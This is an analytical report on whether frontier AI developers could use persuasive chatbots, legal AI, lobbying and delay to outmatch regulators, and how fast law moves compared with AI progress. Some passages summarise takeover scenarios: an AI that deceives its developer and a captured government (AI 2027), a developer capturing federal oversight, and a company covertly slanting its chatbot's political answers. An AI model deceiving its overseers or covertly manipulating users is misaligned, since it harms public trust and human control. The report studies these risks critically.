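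A month after people talked to GPT-4o, roughly 40 per cent of the original effect on their views remained. But the experiments paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to debate appliance standards or liability law with a chatbot. If 2 per cent of the electorate had a conversation that raised their agreement by 12 points, average agreement across the whole electorate would rise by about a quarter of a point, and about a tenth of a point would remain a month later. That would change the result of only a very close ballot measure. The experiments also didn't compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not show whether it is better than a trained canvasser.

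Smaller developers can build persuasive chatbots too. The researchers trained a separate program to pick the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies. When they applied it to a small model that anyone can download, that model became as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A large developer's main advantage would be the audience its chatbot already has. If a company secretly changed its chatbot's answers about AI regulation, it could reach people who would never open a political advertisement. It would also risk losing their trust if anyone found out, and researchers could look for the change by asking the chatbot the same questions every week.

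### Trials with law students

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of how AI affects legal work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Using the model made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent, a legal tool that looks up sources. Each of 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations (Michigan Law, 2025). The tasks included drafting a contract, writing to a client and analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 50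 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. The students did especially well with AI when writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints, which are close to what lobbyists and litigators do.

In a further trial, published in April 2026, about 100 Minnesota law students summarised a set of legal materials, answered questions about them, applied them to a client's problem and revised the result, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. One group could use AI for the summary, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that its summaries were 50 to 70 per cent better. That group also did better on the next tasks, when nobody had AI. Everyone then revised their memo with AI, and weak memos improved while some strong ones got worse.

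This last result matters for large companies, whose experienced lawyers start from strong drafts. The trials show that AI makes beginners considerably more useful, but not that it improves the work of a partner leading a constitutional challenge. Reading aids can also save time without adding much quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a complaint cut working time by 30 per cent with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone did not help.

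### Legal research compared with lawyers

AI already does at least as well as lawyers on some legal questions. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a test that compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers working without AI. All four systems matched or beat the lawyers' accuracy and scored within four points of one another. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’* notes that some of the most important legal AI companies did not take part, so the result may not represent the best tools on sale.

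Law professors also seem to like AI answers. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* discusses a study in which professors compared short answers to contract-law questions. They preferred Google Gemini's answers to human ones in 74 to 77 per cent of comparisons across question types, including recall of rules, hypothetical cases and policy.

Models score much lower on harder research questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions about American law written by practising lawyers, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it contained every point and all its citations checked out. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 per cent of questions, although it earned 85 per cent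 of the available partial credit. Without search tools, it passed on 8.7 per cent.

Scores have risen since then. As of 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.8 per cent on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which uses 208 of these questions, and three other models were half a point behind. One of them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max, took about five minutes per question, at a cost of about 59 cents. The best scores were 70 per cent in administrative law, which governs agency rules, and 55 per cent in constitutional law. Models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, as a lawyer must in a dispute over whether a federal law preempts a state one.

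No lawyers took the same test, so these scores do not show whether the models are worse than lawyers. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time to prepare, and a lawyer working alone under time pressure would probably also miss some of the required points. The scores do show that a company would have to check the answers before filing them.

The legal AI company Harvey has built a benchmark with longer assignments, such as reviewing a folder of contracts and writing a report. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs 120 of them and gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented claim. These are some of the results as of early December 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting:

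| System | Assignments fully correct | Required points met | Serious invented claims per assignment | Cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

The large gap between the first two columns of figures follows mostly from arithmetic. If an assignment had 27 required points and a system had an independent 94.4 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 27 only 21 per cent of the time (0.944²⁷). A system at that level could already save most of the work for a lawyer who reviews the draft and adds one or two missing points. The scores also depend somewhat on the test conditions. Vals AI (2026) ran Harvey's benchmark with its own set-up and gives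 Claude Fable 5.2 only 5.0 per cent.

All of these tests start from a question that somebody has already framed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well AI serves people without a lawyer, who may not know which facts matter or what to ask. The scores are better evidence of how well it serves a client whose lawyer has already worked that out. The companies that challenge technology laws have such lawyers, so they can expect to gain more from these tools than a citizen who wants to defend those laws.

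### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Products built for lawyers have reduced the problem but not removed it. Drozdov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which commercial legal tools gave false information for 17 to 33 per cent of queries. In their own test, 4.3 per cent of answers contained every required point but failed because a link was invalid or led to the wrong source.

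In Artificial Analysis' comparison, the current system with the fewest serious errors of this kind makes about one per 33 assignments, while Muse Spark 1.3 makes more than one per assignment. Yet Muse Spark also met the largest share of required points, so a thorough and convincing document can still contain a claim that would embarrass its author in court.

Somebody therefore has to check the work, which can be hard. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand an AI answer about an unfamiliar problem well enough to judge it, and that this helps explain why legal practice has changed little.

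Errors are less of a deterrent in lobbying than in court. A lawyer who invents a precedent can lose the judge's trust and pay a fine, but when a trade association includes a few false claims in a 2,000-page comment, the main effect is that the agency's staff have to spend time disproving them. Unreliable AI would therefore do a company the least harm in the form of influence that Wagner described.

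### Trial strategy

Decisions about where to sue, whether to settle and which argument to drop have no single correct answer, so Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and advice to clients. The cigarette makers won for so long mainly because their strategy was to make every lawsuit too expensive to continue. A benchmark that scores correct citations would not have measured the quality of that strategy. No good measure exists of whether AI can devise such a plan, but AI could plainly make one cheaper to carry out, for instance by drafting hundreds of document requests.

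A company might also use AI to rehearse a case before simulated jurors. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether some behaviour was reasonable, which juries often have to decide. The models' answers tended to favour the government and corporations more than people's did. A developer that tested its defence on them might be too confident and turn down a settlement it should have accepted. This would matter more in a case like Megan Garcia's, over a child's death, than in a constitutional challenge, where judges decide the legal questions.

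### What developers do with their own models

The legal profession has adopted AI tools quickly. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech* cites a survey of 1,300 legal professionals in which 69 per cent said they used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31 per cent in 2025. The most common uses were drafting correspondence and general research.

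OpenAI sells AI for legal work and has described using it for some of its own. In September 2026, it launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). Briefly's *Inside the battle in legal tech to 'OpenAI-proof' its business* reports that OpenAI had earlier published an account of internal tools that help run its business, including one for contracts, and that OpenAI was the first investor in Harvey.

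There is no comparable public evidence that frontier developers use their models to draft bills, plan lobbying or prepare lawsuits against regulation. They very likely do, since their staff have easy access to the tools and good reason to use them. But nobody has shown that AI wrote any part of Anthropic's draft federal bill, OpenAI's letters to governors or the 134-page table of amendments that Meta sent to European governments. American lobbying reports list clients, issues and payments, but not the software used to write a letter. Nay asked in 2023 whether disclosure law should change to cover AI. Unless it does, the use of these models in lobbying will stay mostly hidden from the public.

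## Whether better legal AI gives an edge when governments and courts use it too

Anyone can buy good legal AI, so a developer that uses it to write amendments or briefs may face an agency, a state attorney general or an advocacy group that uses it too. The developer's advantage then depends on how much better its tools are and how much, if at all, extra legal work influences legislators and judges.

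### The argument for a decisive edge

A frontier developer has its best models before anyone else does. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. It adds that access could narrow further if models become more dangerous or competition weakens. A company's lawyers and lobbyists could then work with a system that their opponents won't have for months.

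The company can also run many copies of it. AI 2027, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a leading system with 300,000 copies that each work at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million people. A thousandth of that capacity would be equivalent to 18,000 people, about five times the number of lobbyists who reported working on AI in Washington in 2025. The company also knows its technology better than its regulators do. Officials usually have to ask the people who trained an unreleased model what it can do.

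The most troubling possibility is that the company also supplies the government's AI. 80,000 Hours imagines a developer called Apex AI that holds three of the nine seats on a federal oversight council and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens' own chatbots tell them that the merger serves the national interest, because those chatbots are weaker versions of the two merging companies' models.

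In AI 2027, foreign allies discover that they have seen only obsolete models, and the American government joins the leading developer on a committee to oversee the developer's AI. In one version of the story, the government ends up "sufficiently captured by the AI" that it is unlikely to shut it down. This differs from ordinary regulatory capture because the AI has deceived the company as well as the government.

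*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that no governance existed for models that companies use only internally, and that a small group could use them to gain power undetected. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. But those reports concern mass casualties and very large losses, so they wouldn't cover a thousand copies of a model working on a lobbying campaign.

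None of this is evidence that a developer has such an edge today. The scenarios assume the hardest step, that officials lose every independent source of advice. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that make these scenarios less likely. Competition may keep strong models widely available, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it.

### A model of the contest

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of two sides competing for a political prize. If the developer puts in effort x and its opponents put in effort y, the developer's chance of winning is

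xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

Effort here means useful legal and political work, whatever it costs. The number r measures how strongly effort affects the result. When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. When r is 0, effort makes no difference.

If the two sides start equal, the developer's chances are as follows:

| Case | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 50% | 50% | 50% |
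| AI multiplies only the developer's effort by ten | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| AI multiplies both sides' effort by ten | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AI multiplies only the developer's effort by ten, but effort cannot move 70% of the outcome | 58% | 62% | 65% |

When both sides' effort grows tenfold, the factor 10ʳ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. In the last row, votes or judges' convictions settle 70 per cent of the outcome, and neither side can change that part. If the developer wins half of that fixed part, its overall chance at r = 1 is 0.7 × 50 per cent plus 0.3 × 91 per cent, or about 62 per cent. Even unlimited effort could not raise it above 65 per cent. If the developer won only a fifth of the fixed part, the maximum would be 44 per cent.

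Nobody has measured r or the fixed part for AI legislation. In large studies of lobbying, spending is only weakly linked to success, which suggests that r is low, the fixed part is large, or both.

Cheaper legal work does not necessarily reduce political spending. With r = 1, a prize worth V and a cost of c per unit of effort, each side adds effort until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost. For the side exerting effort x against an opponent's y, this happens when Vy/(x + y)² = c. If the sides are equal, x = V/(4c), so each spends cx = V/4, or $25 million when the prize is worth $100 million. If AI cuts c to a tenth for both, each does ten times as much work, still spends $25 million and still has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

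Giving both sides the same AI also does not remove an existing imbalance between them. Suppose the public has as much at stake as the developer, but its few organised defenders act as though only $10 million were at stake, because the benefit is spread across so many people. Without AI, the developer puts in ten times their effort and wins 91 per cent of the time. It wins just as often when everyone has the same model.

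The model leaves out time, which matters to a company that gains from delay. If both sides send an agency ten times as much material, their chances may stay the same while the decision takes far longer. The model also assumes that more work always helps, but Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores brought in money on his side and made the AI companies an issue in the race. Real contests have more than two sides, since developers often oppose one another. The formula also assumes that x and y are independent, which is false if one side supplies the other's tools.

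### What governments do with AI

The US Department of Transportation has made the boldest claims for AI in rulemaking. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the department showed more than 100 employees in December 2025 how a version of Google's Gemini could draft rules. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to do its share. He told colleagues that rules didn't have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough".

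In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had reportedly used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. Two federal technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a wider effort, and one of them called the claim marketing.

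Other agencies have used AI to find rules to remove. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit Elon Musk had led, built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations. About 100,000 of them were expected to be marked for removal, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the plan projected savings of $1.5 trillion. To repeal a marked rule, an agency normally still has to go through rulemaking again and defend its reasons. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies rules to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

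These examples weaken the assumption that AI in government offsets AI in industry. Government use of AI counters industry's efforts only when officials want to regulate. An agency that uses AI mainly to cut rules may be doing work that the regulated companies would otherwise have paid for.

Tools that sort public comments are a more direct way for an agency to handle companies that flood it with material. If responding would take analysts 200 working days, a tool that made them ten times faster would cut that to 20. Current tools seem to be simpler. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. Sorting comments this way helps little with the duty to answer significant ones, because a neutral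 comment may contain the objection that matters most in court.

An agency's use of AI can also make its rules easier to challenge in court. American agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and SEJ reports former officials' warnings that courts could overturn actions associated with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes similar concerns that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend. A company doesn't face the same risk, because it never has to explain how it wrote its comment on a proposed rule, but it can sue the agency over how it reviewed that comment.

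The United Arab Emirates has gone further in principle, creating a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to oversee the use of AI in writing and revising laws. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a planned database that combines laws with court judgments and government services, so that AI can track the laws' effects and suggest changes. Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* reports that the government expects to make laws up to 70 per cent faster, and that lawyers warn models may misinterpret legal texts. Such a gain would be hard to copy in the United States, where much of the delay comes from votes, public comments and lawsuits rather than drafting.

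### Judges and models

Experiments that give models and judges the same case offer some evidence of what influences each. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The precedent either supported the conviction or went against it, and the defendant was either remorseful or defiant. The judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant and gave little weight to precedent. GPT-4o tended to follow precedent whether or not the defendant was remorseful, much like law students who had taken the same test. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40 per cent of the judges.

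In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A passenger injured in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 chose the legally correct one in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent, so dislike of the cap might explain their choices. Sympathy for one party didn't explain them.

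The experiment counted any departure from the expected answer as an error, even though half the versions used a flexible standard that may have left room for a different choice. The 52 per cent therefore does not mean that judges get half their cases wrong. Posner and Saran add that judges who depart from the strict rule to reach a just result may help the law develop and keep public support.

The results from human judges are rather discouraging for a company with excellent legal AI. The judges had written arguments from both sides and the full text of every source, but the law still didn't determine their decisions. This supports the idea that better briefs can influence only part of the outcome, though the samples were small and nobody's money or freedom was at stake.

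That would change if judges began to rely on models. Before filing a brief, a company could test hundreds of versions on the model the judge uses and submit the one that won most often. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to an identical legal question in up to half of the queries, and a company could exploit that much inconsistency. GPT-5's perfect record is less reassuring than it looks, because the accident case was designed to have a clear answer, and questions such as whether a law is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest usually don't have one.

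Posner and Saran write that judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose models, and some have had to withdraw the results. In letters published by Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025, two federal judges explained faulty rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. In New Jersey, Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case after an intern used ChatGPT for research. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order suspending a state law on diversity programmes in schools after a clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, but this safeguard works best for invented quotations and wrong names, and a one-sided summary of a long record would be much harder to spot.

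### Dependence on the companies that sell the tools

The Department of Transportation's plan to draft safety rules with Google's Gemini could create a conflict of interest, because Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. The department is also becoming a large customer for Google's office software. *Experimental to operational*, a Government Executive page sponsored by Google and one of its partners, says the department began moving more than 60,000 employees to that software in 2025.

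Nobody has shown that Gemini favours Waymo. The department could check by having it draft the same rule several times with the companies' names swapped, but this would catch only a crude bias. It would miss a bias towards driverless cars in general, which a model might pick up from its training data without anyone at Google intending it.

Agencies may also lack the right to inspect the AI products they buy. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the federal rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to making a supplier disclose its training data, model weights or audit logs. An agency that buys a standard product under those rules may be unable to explain its decisions as rulemaking law requires. The purchasing rules are designed for quick deals, which conflicts with the openness that rulemaking demands. The Center for Progressive Reform sees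 the same conflict in the use of a deregulation tool called SweetREX by the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator.

If agencies buy AI more slowly, they would have older models. If a developer's internal model makes its staff twice as effective as the government's version makes officials, the developer's chance of winning an otherwise equal contest rises from 50 to 67 per cent at r = 1. That is a useful edge, but far smaller than the 91 per cent chance it would have if the government used no AI. Governments can also cut off their own access to a model, as the Defense Department did when it excluded Claude.

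AI narrows the gap between advocacy groups and large companies in drafting and research, but leaves most of the gap in staff. For advocacy groups, the price of the tools is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of having lawyers check the output. The best system in the Harvey benchmark costs $7.33 per assignment, so 10,000 assignments would cost $73,300. If a lawyer charging $200 an hour spent one hour checking each, the checking would cost $2 million. A large company can pay that, and it also has internal data and lobbyists whom legislators already know.

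Legislators still have to vote for a bill and a judge still has to sign an order, whoever drafts it. Governors and state attorneys general helped defeat the 2025 moratorium because they wanted to protect their own powers, and better legal analysis would hardly have changed their minds. The argument that legal AI gives a developer a decisive edge therefore depends less on better briefs than on whether officials come to rely on the developer's systems to understand briefs, bills and evidence.

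### Remedies

Rose Hadshar, who studies concentrated power at the research organisation Forethought, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, according to an interview introduced by Qureshi. The contest model supports this, since matching the developer's tools removes the largest advantage in the table. Including several branches matters because a president who opposes regulation could otherwise keep the best tools from Congress and the courts. A law could require developers to offer an internal model to government within, say, 30 days of using it for their own legal work. But this would make the government more dependent on the companies, and putting copies in more offices would make the model easier to steal.

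Buying from more than one developer would reduce the dependence. A committee could have models from two competing developers summarise the same bill and ask its staff to examine every disagreement. This would cost little, and one company could not easily slant both summaries. The check would fail where the developers share an interest, such as avoiding liability.

Someone still has to judge the disagreements, so agencies need their own experts. The American government has been losing them. ProPublica reports that the Department of Transportation has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Newhouse (2025) reports on an event where experts described an "exodus" of technical staff and warned against trusting an answer just because the model sounds confident. Experts are the most expensive remedy, but the others depend on them. An agency without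 them can't tell whether it has received a developer's best model or a weaker one.

A cheaper option is for agencies to publish which model they used, what instructions they gave it and which passages it wrote, so that the public and the courts could check the reasoning. Requiring the same of lobbyists would be less useful, because almost every letter may soon involve some AI and readers would learn very little from a label. Congress could instead require companies to publish any bill text or amendment they give to a legislative office, whoever or whatever wrote it. Anthropic's draft bill improved once a leak let outsiders read it, and such a rule would have made the draft public without a leak.

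## How long laws and lawsuits take, and how fast AI moves

Officials with good AI tools and independent advice can still act too late. A technology can change faster than the law that governs it, so a rule may be out of date before it applies. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem. Official records show fairly precisely how long laws and lawsuits take, but measurements of AI progress are much rougher.

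### From first filing to final decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table divides each duration by 3.6 months to show how many doublings would fit into it at today's pace, not how many took place at the time.

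| Procedure | Start | End | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Introduced 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed 21 April 2021 | Duties began 2 August 2025 | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Proposed 21 April 2021 | Duties begin 2 December 2027 | 79.4 | 22.1 |
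| Average of 16 US agency rules | Agency began work | Final rule published | About 48 | 13.3 |
| Challenge to Proposition 22 | Filed January 2021 | Rejected 25 July 2024 | 42 | 11.7 |
| US antitrust case against Microsoft | Filed 18 May 1998 | Final judgment 12 November 2002 | 53.8 | 14.9 |
| US antitrust case against Google's search business | Filed 20 October 2020 | Ruling on remedies 2 September 2025 | 58.4 | 16.2 |

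The two California bills moved quickly because the legislature has to finish by a fixed date, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto what it passed. But the policy took longer than either bill. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) dates the first bill to February 2024, and the law that eventually replaced it took effect in January 2026, almost 23 months later.

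The figure for agency rules is the least certain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules in 2009. The financial markets regulator's rules took just over a year on average, and the Food and Drug Administration's took seven years. *Safety+Health* reports that Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects, though those completed in 2016 had taken 3.8. The Cato Institute found a median of 13 months and argued that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. Cato's figure includes some rules that agencies issued instantly, and GAO started counting earlier, when an agency first took up the subject. A frontier AI rule would be technical and companies would fight it, so it would probably take longer than Cato's median.

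Antitrust cases are slow partly because a judge must first decide whether the company broke the law and then hold further hearings on what to do about it. In the Microsoft case, a judge ordered a break-up in June 2000, and an appeals court reversed the order a year later, according to CNNMoney's *Microsoft case in brief* (2001). The final judgment, in 2002, was milder. By then AOL had owned Netscape, the browser company whose complaint led to the case, for more than three years.

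Even in a slow case, a court can take account of new technology. ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google, and Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 ruling on remedies also restricted how Google could distribute its Gemini chatbot.

### What 42 months of doubling would mean

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The challenge to Proposition 22 took 42 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 11.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3,250. The best public models in METR's November update had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 3,250 gives about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work.

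The factor of 3,250 should not be treated as a forecast, because a small error in the doubling time compounds over many doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. Even so, a doubling time 10 per cent longer would cut the factor to about 1,600, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 8,000. The formula is useless over a period as long as the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, for which it gives a factor of more than 10 billion.

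The trend may also change. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled only about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 64 in 42 months. Horizons are also harder to measure now that models can do long tasks, because paying people to do the same tasks for comparison is expensive. For the version of the test released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

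A 3,000-fold increase in task length also does not make a model 3,000 times as capable, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

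The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised. METR (2026) explains that doubling it does not double the share of work that AI can take over. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and in early 2026 they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

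Two newer findings concern how far the trend applies to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

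Planning a lobbying campaign takes this kind of judgement, so a developer's political skill may grow more slowly than its models' time horizons. Some dangers that frontier laws address are closer to what METR measures. Breaking into a computer network, for example, is a software task with a checkable result.

Progress could also speed up further. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so legislators who want to know how much time they have cannot check the estimate.

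The pacing problem does not depend on the exact rate. Even if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would grow more than a hundredfold during a four-year rulemaking. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years, the whole change could happen before the agency published its final rule.

### Laws and orders that took days

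Governments can act much faster than the table suggests. On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on banks' bad assets. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and American shares fell by about 7 per cent that day. Both chambers then passed a revised bill, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 October, 13 days after the proposal. In March 2020 the CARES Act, a pandemic relief bill costing about $2 trillion, went from the first Senate draft to the president's signature in eight days, with no senator voting against it.

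These two laws mostly gave money away. Banks, airlines and small businesses wanted them, so the organised interests that usually slow legislation were pressing Congress to hurry. Legislators could also see the harm of waiting every day, as share prices collapsed and businesses closed. A law to restrain frontier developers would impose duties on an organised industry, and the danger might not be visible until it was too late to prevent.

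The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban is a closer comparison, because the company fought it. The House passed the first version eight days after its introduction. Congress then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on 24 April. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, less than nine months after the signing.

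Congress planned for a lawsuit when it wrote the law requiring TikTok's sale. The law sent any challenge straight to a federal appeals court, skipping the trial stage, and set a 270-day deadline for the sale, so the judges knew when they had to decide. Democrats and Republicans also both regarded the app as a threat to national security, and TikTok's American competitors had no reason to defend it. American frontier AI developers would be harder to isolate in this way.

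The law passed quickly, but its enforcement was delayed. President Trump suspended the ban on his first day in office and extended the suspension several times. The deal that transferred control of the American business closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

Courts can act even faster when they only have to preserve the existing situation. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, because the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. Washington State sued over President Trump's first travel ban in January 2017, and a judge suspended the ban nationwide four days later.

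Preliminary injunctions take longer, but they can still come early in a dispute. CNNMoney's *Microsoft case in a nutshell* (2000) records one issued in December 1997, less than two months after the Justice Department went to court over Microsoft's treatment of computer makers. An appeals court overturned it the following June, which can easily happen when a judge issues an order before seeing all the evidence.

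Agencies can also act faster by issuing a rule without first taking comments if they find "good cause", for instance in a public health emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 55 major rules that agencies issued by fast procedures in response to COVID-19, citing good cause for 41. In years without a pandemic, agencies used fast procedures for between two and ten major rules.

### Who gains from delay

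When no rule exists, delay favours the developer. It can sell its models without the cost of compliance, and its customers come to depend on them, which makes a later restriction more disruptive. Cigarette makers avoided compliance costs for decades, and Uber relied on its customers' dependence.

Delay hurts a developer once an order binds it. A final suspension order under the proposed FRONTIER Act would last 90 days. At METR's estimated pace, the best competing models could reach a time horizon 1.8 times as long in those 90 days. The suspended company would want a court to hear its case immediately, even if it had spent years asking for more consultation before any rule took effect. Its critics would have less reason to hurry. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, delay helped the company once an injunction suspended one of the department's orders, but hurt it while the other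 order stayed in force.

Who benefits from a moratorium depends on whom it binds. The proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws would have bound the states, so developers would have gained from every month it lasted. If the nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 obtained an injunction against new models, each month of further litigation would favour the nonprofits.

Delay can also serve the public. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. If legislators had passed it within a year, it would have had no rules for general-purpose models. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it is hard to change. Rapid progress in AI shortens the time between those two stages.

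### Whether AI could shorten the procedure

AI can speed up drafting and analysis, but much of a rulemaking is waiting. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, and an important rule normally goes through it twice, once before it is proposed and again before it is final. The public often gets about two months to comment. Once final, a major rule has to wait another 60 days before it takes effect.

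These steps add up to nine months. In GAO's average case, the final rule appears after 48 months and takes effect two months later, so everything else takes 41 months. If AI made those 41 months of work ten times faster, the total would fall from 50 months to about 13. At METR's estimated pace, the horizon would still grow about twelvefold in that time.

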